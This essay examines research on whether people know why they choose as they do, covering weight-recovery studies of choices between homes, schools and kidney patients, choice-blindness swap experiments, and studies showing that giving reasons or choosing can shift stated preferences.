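Even the stocking study leaves some room for doubt. The shoppers were wrong to think that one pair was better made. But if being last in the row made a pair feel softer, a shopper who said she chose it for its softness was right about one step in how she came to choose it. Nisbett and Wilson concede that people may often have been right that something else mattered more than the planted influence, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

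Another problem is that the experimenters picked influences they expected people to miss. They admit this, and add that their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports, since most of the influences they expected to work had no effect. They are therefore unlikely to have rigged the results, but they studied causes that neither experts nor participants could guess. Shoppers also had little reason to mention position. When an interviewer asks a shopper why she chose a pair of stockings, she looks for its merits, and she knows that lying on the right is not one of them. Someone who says she took a flat for its size is claiming to know how much weight she gave to one of its merits, and the stocking study did not test that kind of claim.

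### Recovering weights from choices

To test that claim, an experimenter needs to know how much size really counted. Suppose that Nora is looking for a flat and cares about size and quiet. The experimenter scores every flat from 0 to 1 on each attribute and shows her pairs in which flat A is larger and flat B is quieter. Let s be the weight she gives to size and q the weight she gives to quiet. If she chooses by adding up the weighted scores, she takes A whenever

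s × (A's lead in size) > q × (B's lead in quiet).

| Pair | A's lead in size | B's lead in quiet | Nora takes | What this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | A | q is less than 2s |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | B | q is more than 0.33s |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | A | q is less than 0.8s |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | B | q is more than 0.6s |

After the first pair, quiet might still count for nearly twice as much as size. After the fourth, it must count for between 0.6 and 0.8 times as much. Nora is therefore right if she now says that size mattered somewhat more to her, and wrong if she says she mainly wanted somewhere quiet. Her choices also show that she did not take the larger flat every time, since she would then have taken A in all four pairs.

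Real people are less consistent, so researchers calculate probabilities. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, use a standard formula which, for Nora's flats, becomes

ln[P(A) ÷ P(B)] = s × (A's lead in size) − q × (B's lead in quiet),

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that she takes each flat. With s = 5 and q = 3.5, she would take A about 79% of the time in the first pair, but only 56% of the time in the third, where the flats are almost equally good by her standards. A computer can then search for the weights that best account for the choices she actually made. Researchers have also used this method to check what language models report about their own choices.

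Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because the method assumes that Nora tends to take the flat she values more. But Nora only has to report what influenced her choices, so the experimenter does not need to know whether size is what she wants in some deeper sense.

### A hundred choices between homes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between two options, each with nine attributes shown in a table. In two of their studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In another they were real films with ratings for attributes such as plot, dialogue and cinematography, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. Each study started with 300 Americans recruited online, and between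 235 and 251 remained after the researchers removed those who failed attention and comprehension checks. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it.

Afterwards, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read descriptions of three shortcuts and said how closely each matched what they had done. One shortcut is to compare the options on a single attribute and ignore the rest. Another is to give equal weight to every attribute one cares about. A third is to note which option is better on each attribute but not by how much, so a slightly larger home gets as much credit for its size as an enormous one. People can combine some of these, which gives six possible methods, including the full weighted sum, which uses no shortcuts.

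The researchers then worked out which method and which weights best fitted each person's choices. They tested the procedure on simulated choosers whose methods they knew, and it identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them. Only 40% of the real participants used the full weighted sum. Studies from the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone did, so Morris and colleagues think those studies probably misjudged how much people knew.

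Each person's score was the correlation between the nine weights she reported and the nine that fitted her choices. A correlation of 1 means the two sets rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. One of the home studies gave everyone the same set of choices, while the other generated new ones for each person.

| Measure | Homes, same choices for all | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
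|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, for each person's three weightiest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| People who reported the correct method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the participants in the home studies, and 15% in the film study, had used a single attribute. They could get a correlation close to 1 just by naming that attribute, which most could do. But leaving them out lowers the averages only slightly, as the table shows. The averages could also have been high because people knew which attributes they had ignored, but participants who had to judge the relative weights of their three most heavily weighted attributes still did well, at least with homes.

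People knew less about their method. They identified it correctly two to three times as often as random guessing would, which is right one time in six, but most still got some part of it wrong. Someone may know that she cared more about a home's size than its kitchen without knowing whether she considered how much larger one home was.

Individual scores ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Some of this variation may be noise, since a correlation over nine attributes is a rough measure of one person's accuracy. Participants also filled in questionnaires about how much they reflect on themselves and how much insight they have, and their answers did not predict their accuracy. If this result holds, people who believe they know themselves well are no more likely than others to be right about why they chose a flat.

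Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results of the home studies. Their average forecast for the correlation was 0.44. Three predicted 0.80, the highest forecast. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, with an average of 0.32. But the scientists predicted on average that 36% of people would report the correct method, which was almost exactly right. So they badly underestimated how well people know what they cared about, but they did not underestimate self-knowledge in general.

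### Why the choosers beat their observers

The participants might still have been applying common sense to their own behaviour, as Nisbett and Wilson described. To find out, Morris and colleagues paired new participants, called observers, with people from the first home study and the film study. Each observer saw one person's choices, pressed the same buttons, and then answered the same questions about how that person had chosen. Unlike the original choosers, observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

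The observers did worse, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which were 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the choosers'. Choosers were also 24 to 35% more likely than observers to identify the correct method, but this evidence is weaker than the evidence on weights. Several of the differences in method only just reached statistical significance, and on one measure there was no clear difference in the film study. The choosers' advantage in reporting weights is also more informative than the earlier comparisons, because these observers had watched 100 choices, whereas the outsiders who guessed about the word pairs and the crib had only the experimental materials.

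Still, 0.63 is a good score for someone with no access to the chooser's mind. A friend who had watched Nora turn down one small flat after another would already know much of what she could tell him.

The remaining advantage need not come from introspection. A chooser might remember homes she has rented, or already believe that she is the kind of person who would hate a small one. Morris and colleagues found that people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about themselves, and that observers who resembled their choosers in age, race and similar respects guessed no better. Both groups should have done better if such beliefs explained the advantage. These checks make the explanation less likely but don't rule it out, because two people of the same age and background can have quite different ideas about themselves.

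Another possibility follows from Moran's view that people often learn what they want by making up their minds. A participant who faces 100 tables of nine attributes may decide early to go by size. If she keeps to that rule, she can later report it because she remembers adopting it, without observing her own mental processes. An observer would have to work the rule out. Her knowledge would be private and useful, but it would not show that she could detect a preference she had never put into words. Carruthers could also accept the result, because a chooser who had muttered "too small" to herself would have evidence that her observer lacked.

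The studies also made accurate reports easier by giving participants a table of attributes. Most choices in life do not come with one, and people may be less aware of features that nobody has listed for them. The decisions mattered little, and people may weigh the features of imaginary homes differently from those of a home they are about to lease. Morris and colleagues add that people may be less accurate about choices between other people, where they have reasons not to notice or admit their biases. Participants described their choices only afterwards, so the studies do not show what they could have said while choosing, or how well they could predict their next choice.

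### Schools and kidneys

Some of these doubts would matter less if people did equally well in other domains, but the results are mixed. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) asked people to choose a high school for a child. Participants made 14 choices, each among three imaginary schools described by seven attributes, such as graduation rate and average test score. They then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. In the first study, which included parents and non-parents, the average correlation between the weights people stated and those inferred from their choices was 0.52. In a second sample, of only parents of children aged 14 to 19, it was 0.54. Replacing some academic attributes with others, such as crime rates and emotional support, did not make the stated weights match the inferred ones any better.

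The correlations of 0.54 for schools and 0.80 for homes measure different things, so they don't show that people know their minds better about homes than about schools. Cash and Oppenheimer tested, for each attribute, whether people who claimed to give it more weight than other people really gave it more. Morris and colleagues compared each person's claimed and actual weights across attributes. If every parent gave graduation rates three times as much weight as parents' ratings of the school, and said so, each would do very well on the test used for homes. The correlation across parents could still be close to zero, because the parents would not differ from one another.

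Fourteen choices also give a rougher estimate of someone's weights than a hundred do. Cash and Oppenheimer allowed for this by simulating people who followed their stated weights exactly. These simulated choosers averaged only 0.77 to 0.79 in the first three studies, so the parents' 0.54 is closer to the best achievable score than it looks, though still clearly below it. But the simulated choosers all used a full weighted sum. If many real participants took shortcuts, as they did with homes, part of the remaining gap may reflect the analysis rather than a lack of self-knowledge.

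Another of their measures, how often a participant's stated and revealed weights would pick different schools, is easier to interpret. This happened in 16 to 21% of choices, so a parent who asked someone to choose by her stated weights would get the school her revealed weights favored about four times out of five. When the schools differed, the study could not show which one she would prefer on reflection. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding that parents are likely to choose schools badly and that policies which rely on parents to choose should take account of this. The study also included no observers, so it cannot show whether parents know more about their weights than a stranger could infer.

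Keswani and colleagues studied moral judgements to find out whether an AI system for allocating kidneys could learn people's preferences from their choices. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, based on eight features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependents and past violent crimes. They did this 60 times per session, in up to five sessions over about two weeks. Those who finished all five then scored and ranked the features by how much each had mattered.

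Participants who answered consistently when a pair of patients was repeated tended to use few features. Surprisingly, their scores matched their choices less well than those of less consistent participants. Keswani and colleagues think this is because the consistent participants named more features as important than they had used. The evidence is weak, because the difference between groups was borderline significant (p = 0.05), there was no significant difference when participants ranked the features or described their strategy in their own words, and only 132 people completed all five sessions. Even so, Byrne's procedure would lead people to make this error. Someone who asks herself what should matter in giving out a kidney will think of several things, even if she decided almost every case by life expectancy.

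Participants' choices were also inconsistent, which makes it harder to decide what their reports should match. They changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20% of the time on average, and some shifted the importance they gave to different features from one session to the next. A report given at the end might describe the last session accurately and the first one badly.

### Causes people can and cannot report

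People explain their choices most accurately when the choices depend on features they can see and treat as reasons. Most people who chose by a single attribute could name it, and many others could say roughly how much each attribute had counted. This agrees with Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 claim that reports will be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. They also claimed that even accurate reports come from common-sense theories, not introspection. That is harder to maintain now, because observers who shared those theories and saw every choice were still less accurate than the choosers.

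People explain their behavior least accurately when what influenced them does not seem like a reason. In a 1931 experiment, the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart for anyone to hold both. One solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier wandered past and casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even when he pressed them. Some had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that helped no one, and all of them said that this was what had helped. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. However the researchers asked, people denied that the presence of others had affected them.

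These failures are compatible with the good results for homes, even in the same person making the same choice. Morris and colleagues randomly varied which home appeared on the left so that a general preference for one side would not distort the weights, and they did not ask participants about such a preference. A renter could know that size mattered most to her without knowing that she also tended to favour whichever home was on the right.

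However, people can fail to notice an influence even when it is visible and plausible. In one study, Cash and Oppenheimer added an invented overall grade for each school, like those on real rating websites. Participants could see the grade alongside the other attributes, and it was an obvious basis for choosing. In the four groups that had the grade, it carried between 12 and 17% of the weight in participants' choices on average, but they reported only 6 to 12%. Perhaps people dislike admitting that they relied on someone else's verdict, or perhaps they looked at the grade first and then remembered only the details that agreed with it.

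People also report influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson describe the readers who were sure that the messy crib had moved them, and viewers who watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise made no detectable difference to the viewers' ratings, but 55% said it had lowered at least one of them. This suggests that some of the reasons a person lists are better evidence than others. If Nora says she took the flat for its size, that is fairly good evidence that size mattered, particularly if it was one of a few things she was comparing. If she adds that the landlord's friendly manner and the colour of the door also helped, she may just be listing things that could have helped.

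Morris and colleagues propose an experiment that would combine the two approaches. Subtle visual cues can change how much weight people give to an attribute, in ways that would be hard to predict. An experimenter could use such a cue to make people give more weight to size, and then ask them how their choices had changed. If they described the change correctly, it would be hard to explain how they knew by appealing to a common-sense theory or to long acquaintance with their own tastes.

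## Experiments that secretly swap what people chose

Another way to test self-knowledge is to let a person choose and then secretly swap what they get. If Nora asks for wine and her host hands her a beer, she will normally object. If she instead thanked him and explained why she had wanted a beer, he might wonder whether she had really wanted the wine.

### Two faces and a hidden card

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a similar experiment with photographs. An experimenter showed each participant two black-and-white pictures of women, and the participant pointed to the one she found more attractive. He laid the pictures face down, slid one across the table and asked her to pick it up and say why she had chosen it. In three of the fifteen rounds, each picture had a second card hidden behind it that showed the other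 woman. The experimenter slid over the card hidden behind the participant's choice and covered the picture she had chosen with his sleeve. About two seconds after pointing, she was holding the picture she had rejected and explaining why she preferred it.

Two of the 120 participants saw how the trick worked, so the researchers left them out. The other 118 went through 354 swaps in total and reported only 46 (13%) at the time. The researchers counted any sign that something had gone wrong as a report, not only a clear complaint. Participants reported more swaps when they had unlimited time to look, but no more than 27% even when the faces were also dissimilar.

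Afterwards the researchers asked increasingly specific questions, starting with what people thought of the experiment. They ended by describing the swaps and asking whether people had noticed anything like that. Anyone who said yes could look through the pictures and pick out the swapped ones. Even counting these later detections, people noticed at most 26% of the swaps. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness.

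### Reversed opinions

People may not care much which stranger's face they pointed to, so the same group tested moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, approached people in a park, and 160 agreed to rate twelve moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news. One statement was that governments should forbid large-scale surveillance of email as a means of fighting crime and terrorism.

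Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When a participant folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed a new set of statements, some with the opposite meaning. Someone who had rated forbidding surveillance an 8 now saw her 8 beside the claim that governments should permit it. The experimenter asked her to read out three of the statements, two of them reversed, and to explain her ratings. He also asked whether she agreed, to check that she understood what each rating now implied.

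Participants immediately corrected 33.8% of the reversed principles and 48.6% of the reversed issues, and 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. They were more likely to correct reversals of opinions they held strongly, but still missed 31% of reversals when they had originally answered 1 or 9. Those who objected nearly always assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

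That last detail suggests how someone with a firm opinion might accept a reversal. She sees her own mark on the page, has no reason to suspect a trick, and may trust the mark over her memory. Still, it is surprising that people then argued for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. The study is only indirectly about preferences, because agreeing with a statement differs from ranking one option above another.

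### From a missed swap to an unknown preference

Accepting a swap shows that people did not know what they preferred only if they failed to notice the swap because of that ignorance. They might instead have forgotten which picture they chose, had no real preference between the two, or trusted the experimenter more than themselves. They might also have noticed the swap and said nothing.

Participants may miss a swap because they forget which face they pointed to, even if they know which one they find more attractive. Johansson and colleagues did not favor this explanation, because theories of decision-making assume that people do not forget what they intended within two seconds. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) tested it in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, using ratings instead of pairs. Their 88 participants used a ten-point scale to rate how sympathetic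 twenty women looked, then saw their ratings again and explained ten of them. The computer had changed three of the ten by three points each. Participants detected 40.5% of the changes.

Later the researchers told participants that some ratings had been false and asked them to recall the originals. They gave exactly the original rating about 46% of the time, whether or not the computer had changed it, and gave the false rating in only 2.7% of the altered cases. They were not significantly worse at recalling the ratings whose alteration they had missed. Sagana and colleagues could not tell whether people remembered their first rating or looked at the face and judged it again. Either way, people who had accepted a false rating could often still say what they really thought of the woman, which is hard to explain if they had never known.

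Another problem is that some participants may have been indifferent. If Nora finds two faces about equally attractive and picks one only because she has to, she has no preference to be wrong about. Johansson and colleagues found that people missed swaps between dissimilar faces as often as between similar ones, but this doesn't rule out indifference. They measured how alike the women looked, and two women can look quite different and be equally attractive. Indifference can't explain everything, though, because people also accepted reversals of opinions they had placed at the very end of the scale.

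Trust in the experimenter also matters. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues ran the face experiment on a computer with 77 students, who explained each choice by clicking a button such as "Eyes" or "Nose". One button read "I chose the other card". Between the first and second of three swaps, a fake Windows error stopped the program for two of the three groups, and an actor came to fix it. He seemed competent in front of one group and admitted to the other that he did not really know how to deal with such errors.

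Before the error, each group reported 11 to 15% of the swaps. On the next swap, 44% of students who had met the incompetent experimenter clicked the button, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no error. By the last swap, the groups no longer differed significantly. The bungled repair could not have taught students which face they found more attractive. It may have made them look more carefully or made them more willing to report a swap, but the experiment does not show which.

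If it made them readier to speak up, some students in the other groups were noticing swaps and staying quiet. Earlier studies had given some reason to suspect this. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) tested 32 people in Singapore, who reported only 16.9% of the swaps as they happened. Twelve people reported at least one swap at the time, and another twelve mentioned the swaps afterwards, when a questionnaire asked whether they had noticed any problems with the task. Once participants learned that the computer had shown some of them the wrong face, 81% said it had happened to them. Taya and colleagues warn that some of these later answers could be guesses, but the twelve who mentioned swaps in response to the general question had not yet been told about them. Seven of the twelve who reported a swap at the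 time failed to report later ones, although they already had reason to expect more.

The gap was even larger in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues, 2014), which studied German schoolchildren aged 11 to 16. About 10% reported a swap between two classroom chairs when it happened, but about 56% identified it afterwards. Believing that their headmaster would use their answers to buy chairs for the school made no difference. Scores on a questionnaire measuring the need for approval did not predict who reported the swap, which counts against the idea that people keep quiet to please the experimenter. However, a general questionnaire may be a poor guide to what someone will do when a stranger seems to have made a mistake.

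### Noticing and saying nothing

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, designed two experiments to find out how often people notice a swap without reporting it. In the first, 41 people saw thirty pairs of colour photographs on a computer and chose one from each pair. In the second, 23 people did the same with black-and-white pictures of women's faces. The experimenters swapped eight of each person's choices. The chosen or swapped picture appeared for five seconds while a camera measured the person's pupils, and then the person explained the choice aloud. Pupils widen when people are surprised, so the measurements might show that a person had noticed something even if she said nothing.

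At the end, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything special. They then revealed the swaps, asked participants why they had kept quiet, and had them mark which of the thirty pairs on a sheet they thought had involved a swap.

| Measure | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41 | 23 |
| Swaps reported at the time | 56.4% | 59.8% |
| Unreported swaps identified afterwards | 83% (115 of 138) | 29% (20 of 68) |
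| Reported swaps identified afterwards | 86% | 53% |
| Unswapped pairs marked by mistake | 3% | 9% |

For photographs, there is strong evidence that people noticed more swaps than they reported. Afterwards, they identified unreported swaps almost as often as reported ones, and they rarely marked a pair that had not been swapped, so they were not just guessing. The ten people who had reported nothing during the experiment identified, on average, nearly seven of their eight swaps. Of the 41 participants, 30 mentioned the changes before the researchers revealed them.

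Most people who had reported only some of the swaps said they had first thought they pressed the wrong key or the experiment had a fault. Nine of the ten who had reported nothing thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Only ten people reported the first swap when it happened, but 31 identified it later. Participants seem to have waited until they were sure the mistake was not theirs, so a count of immediate complaints is misleading.

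The result for faces is much weaker support for the same conclusion. People identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. The test may have missed some that they had noticed, because they also failed to identify almost half of the swaps they had reported aloud. One can make a rough correction. Suppose that people identify 53% of the swaps they notice and mark 9% of those they miss, the same proportion as for unswapped pairs. If n is the share of unreported swaps that they noticed, then

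0.53n + 0.09(1 − n) = 0.29,

which gives n ≈ 0.45. So people may have noticed a little under half of the swaps they did not report. The true figure could be higher, since saying something aloud makes it easier to remember. It could also be lower, because someone who sees the two faces again may realise only then that she would never have chosen the one she explained.

That second possibility applies to the photographs too. People filled in the sheet after the researchers had revealed the swaps, so a person could remember explaining a picture of a beach, see that she preferred the picture beside it, and infer that the two had been swapped. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In the face experiment, about half of those who answered the first question mentioned the swaps, but after being told about them, everyone who answered claimed to have noticed. Some of those people may have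 been sincerely mistaken.

In both experiments, people's pupils were wider when the computer showed the wrong picture, even when they did not report the swap. Pupil size did not predict which swaps a person would report. Participants evidently responded in some way to the wrong picture even when they said nothing, but a wider pupil does not show that they knew what was wrong. The samples were small, with usable recordings from 35 people for photographs and 21 for faces. Only 16 recordings from the photograph experiment covered swaps that people neither reported nor identified, too few to show whether their pupils had widened.

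Another difficulty is that the photograph experiment asked participants to pick the picture they thought had received the higher rating in a competition, not the one they liked best. The researchers offered half of them better odds in a raffle for correct answers. Someone can remember such a guess without knowing anything about her own taste. The face experiment did ask people whom they found more attractive, but the later identifications in that experiment were poor.

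Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments and estimate that people noticed 65.5% of the swaps they did not report. But 115 of the 135 swaps behind that figure come from the photographs. The researchers say they have conclusive evidence that people in computer experiments often notice swaps without reporting them. That claim seems fair for the photographs but too strong for the faces, which are more like the material in the original study.

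People seem to notice swaps more often when they have a clear preference. In both experiments, participants were more likely to report a swap if they had felt confident about their choice. With faces, they also reported more swaps when other people had given the two women clearly different attractiveness ratings. Some participants said while explaining a swapped photograph that the two women had been very similar or that they could have picked either. According to Grassi and colleagues, children in another study who chose between familiar brands of chocolate detected about 85% of swaps. The chance to win money in the photograph experiment made no detectable difference to how often participants noticed.

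### The original group's case

Johansson and Hall's group at Lund University does not appear to have published a reply to these experiments, but it had already considered whether its participants were noticing the swaps and keeping quiet. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews had ruled out the idea that people were afraid to say something odd was going on. In the original study, before revealing the swaps, the researchers asked anyone who had shown no suspicion whether they would notice if someone switched the faces. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% said they would. Many were surprised when they learned what had happened, and some could hardly believe it.

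Hall and colleagues add that a final interview may produce too many reports of noticing, because someone who has just argued against her own opinion has a reason to claim she suspected something. The same could be true of the people who told Grassi and colleagues that they had noticed. The surprise is harder to explain away and is good evidence that some people really missed the card trick. They may have been more likely to miss it than a swap on a screen, since most people have pressed a wrong key before but have no reason to think a photograph can change as it slides across a table. Grassi and colleagues expect that people also notice card swaps without saying so, but did not test this.

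The Lund group had already reported pupil measurements in a 2023 preprint. As Grassi and colleagues describe it, pupils widened even when people accepted a swap, which the group suggested reflected extra mental effort without awareness of the swap. Grassi and colleagues object that the experiment did not test whether people could identify the swaps afterwards, so it could not separate swaps they missed from swaps they noticed but did not mention. The objection is reasonable, but their own face experiment does not settle whether people consciously noticed the swaps. Pupils widened even for swaps that people neither reported nor identified, so people may have noticed these swaps and forgotten them, or never consciously noticed them.

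Someone who says "that's not the one I chose" may be remembering where she reached rather than which face she liked, so her complaint is not certain evidence that she remembers what she wanted. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they had reached it by an incorrect movement.

### Reasons for a rejected picture

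Because people explained their choices aloud, these experiments also recorded reasons that could not have led to those choices. In the original study, independent raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between those explanations and the rest. Some people cited features that only the face in their hand had. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman might say they liked her dark hair. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for example by praising a woman's smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. These people apparently still knew something about their original choice, although they had accepted the wrong picture.

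In 2006 Johansson and colleagues compared 163 explanations people gave for choosing a face that had been secretly swapped in with 228 explanations for faces they had actually chosen. They encouraged some participants to talk for up to a minute, in case longer answers revealed a difference. They counted different kinds of words and used a statistical method that compares texts by meaning, but found very few differences between the two sets. Their earlier paper had raised the radical possibility that confabulation is normal, so that one would need special evidence to believe any explanation was true.

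The similarity does not support such a general suspicion. A woman who chose a face for its large eyes and a woman who is inventing a reason may both say "I like her eyes", and we can't tell from the words which of them is right. Morris and colleagues were able to check what had mattered to people in choosing between homes, and found that people's own accounts were often fairly accurate.

Some people who explained their choice of a swapped picture were also not confabulating, because they did not believe what they said. Ten people in the photograph experiment reported no swaps, yet all ten said that they had noticed them, and eight said that they had given reasons for the picture they had rejected. One participant was visibly surprised by the first two wrong pictures and exclaimed that they had not chosen them, but then explained the choice anyway. People like this knew what they had chosen,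 but said something good about the picture on the screen because the experimenter seemed to want them to.

A fluent, detailed and confident explanation is poor evidence that the speaker chose for that reason, or even that she chose that option, because almost anyone can find something to praise in a photograph. But an invented reason doesn't show that the speaker did not know what she preferred. She may play along at first and then be persuaded by her own explanation, and in some swap experiments people later rated the rejected option more highly.

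## Experiments on whether choosing or giving reasons changes a preference

If people can talk themselves into liking a picture they rejected, then asking someone about her preferences may change them. For example, when an experimenter asks Nora why she likes a painting, the question may make her look at it differently. She may then accurately report a preference she did not have before she was asked, although the experimenter wanted to learn about the one she already had.

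### Reasons for liking a jam

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' opinions of strawberry jams with those of experts. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* describes the procedure. Each student tasted five jams, chosen to vary in quality as judged by trained tasters. Half the students then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the rest wrote about why they had chosen their major. Everyone then rated the jams. The ratings of students who had written about their major agreed fairly well with the experts', with a correlation of 0.55. The correlation was only 0.11 for students who had explained their opinions of the jams.

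One explanation is that people can taste that a jam is good without knowing what makes it good. When they have to give reasons, they think of features that are easy to name, such as chunkiness, and then rate the jam by those. Nisbett and Wilson had argued that people often invent plausible reasons for their choices. The jam study suggests that people then act on the reasons they invent.

In a second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the choices of students who did neither. Analysing reasons seems to have drawn attention to the wrong features, whereas evaluating every attribute made the courses look more alike.

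The MIT Press Reader raises two problems with the jam study. Most students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they may have partly forgotten the tastes and relied on whatever was easy to describe. In an early version of the study, five students gave their reasons right after tasting each jam, and their ratings agreed better with the experts'. But five people are too few to show much. The students' ratings also matched their written reasons very closely, perhaps because they wanted to seem consistent.

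It is also unclear why a student should agree with experts about jam. If she likes the runny one, buying it is not a mistake. How well the finding replicates is unclear too. FORRT's *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, a database page that pairs 145 findings from that journal with later replication attempts, has no entry for the jam study, though there may be attempts it doesn't list.

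### Posters to take home

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, used the choosers' own later opinions in place of the experts'. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". About half the women, picked at random, wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. The experimenter threw the written reasons in the bin, and all the women rated the posters anonymously. The experimenter then told each woman she could take a poster home, and left the room while the woman chose. The posters were rolled up with the blank side out so that the experimenter could not see which one was taken.

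Of the 21 women who had not given reasons, 20 took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. On average 25 days later, another experimenter, who did not know which women had given reasons, reached 40 of the women by telephone. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. On a standardised scale, the women who had given reasons scored −0.26 for satisfaction and the others scored 0.26.

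The women's written reasons may explain why their choices changed. They gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them (1.95 against 0.92 per poster), but nearly as many against the paintings as for them. Perhaps it is easier to say what is good about a humorous poster than about a Monet. The ratings they then gave correlated strongly with their reasons (0.93 on average). Wilson and colleagues suggest that, once the posters were at home, the women stopped thinking about their reasons, went back to their usual way of looking at pictures, and were disappointed.

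One result that fits this explanation well is that the women who gave reasons liked their chosen poster as much as the others did when they chose it, so their dissatisfaction must have come later. But if they were unhappy because their reasons had led them to the wrong poster, those who still chose a painting should have been satisfied. They scored −0.10 on the same scale, while women who chose a painting without giving reasons scored 0.23. The groups are too small to settle the matter, since only six women who gave reasons and chose a humorous poster answered the later questions. Giving reasons might also have reduced satisfaction in some other way, for example by making faults in the paintings easier to remember. The experimenters also never asked the women what they thought of the posters before they wrote anything, so the preference they supposedly returned to is inferred from the women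 who gave no reasons.

Wilson and colleagues do not conclude that introspection is generally harmful. They cite earlier work in which people who focused on their feelings without trying to explain them did not change their attitudes in the same way. They also expect little harm when the real reasons are easy to state, as they are for preferring one can opener to another. Women who had taken several art courses seemed less affected than those who had taken few, perhaps because their thoughts about paintings were more consistent, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

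These findings bear on the philosophers' accounts of how people learn what they want. Katherine, who wonders whether she wants another child, pays attention to her envy and her daydreams, and she might be fairly safe as long as she does not try to explain them too soon. On Moran's account, Nora weighs reasons and makes up her mind, which is close to what the women with the questionnaires did. Those women reported their preferences accurately, since they took home the posters they had just said they liked, but the preferences did not last.

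### How ratings can change without any change in taste

Choosing might also alter a preference without anyone asking for reasons. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested this with the free-choice design. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Typically the chosen item goes up and the rejected one goes down. Researchers call this spreading of alternatives and measure it as

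(change in the chosen item's rating) − (change in the rejected item's rating).

The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance. People feel discomfort at having passed up something they like, and they relieve it by deciding that they did not like it so much. A rival explanation is self-perception, in which people take their own choice as evidence of what they like. This would fit Carruthers's view that people read their own minds much as they read other people's.

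In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that ratings of the chosen and rejected items would move apart after a choice even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose Nora's true value for a Monet poster is 5.5 and her true value for a Van Gogh is 4.5. Her ratings vary a little from one occasion to the next, and the first time she happens to give both posters a 5. She then chooses the Monet because she likes it more. When she rates them again, her ratings will on average be 5.5 for the Monet and 4.5 for the Van Gogh.

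| | Monet (chosen) | Van Gogh (rejected) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value throughout | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| First rating | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Second rating, on average | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1 |

The spread is (5.5 − 5) − (4.5 − 5) = 1, although Nora's tastes haven't changed. Her choice revealed a difference that the first ratings had missed, and the experimenter used that choice to predict which rating would rise. If she chose the better poster only 80% of the time, the average spread would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The average would be zero only if her choices were unrelated to her preferences.

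Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated experiments in which ten imaginary people rated 80 items, chose between them and rated them again. They ran the simulation 10,000 times with each person's true preferences fixed, and the ratings of chosen and rejected items still moved apart. The effect was largest for difficult choices and barely noticeable when one item had a much higher first rating than the other, because an experimenter learns little from an easy choice that the first ratings had not already shown. Psychologists had treated this difference between difficult and easy choices as evidence of dissonance.

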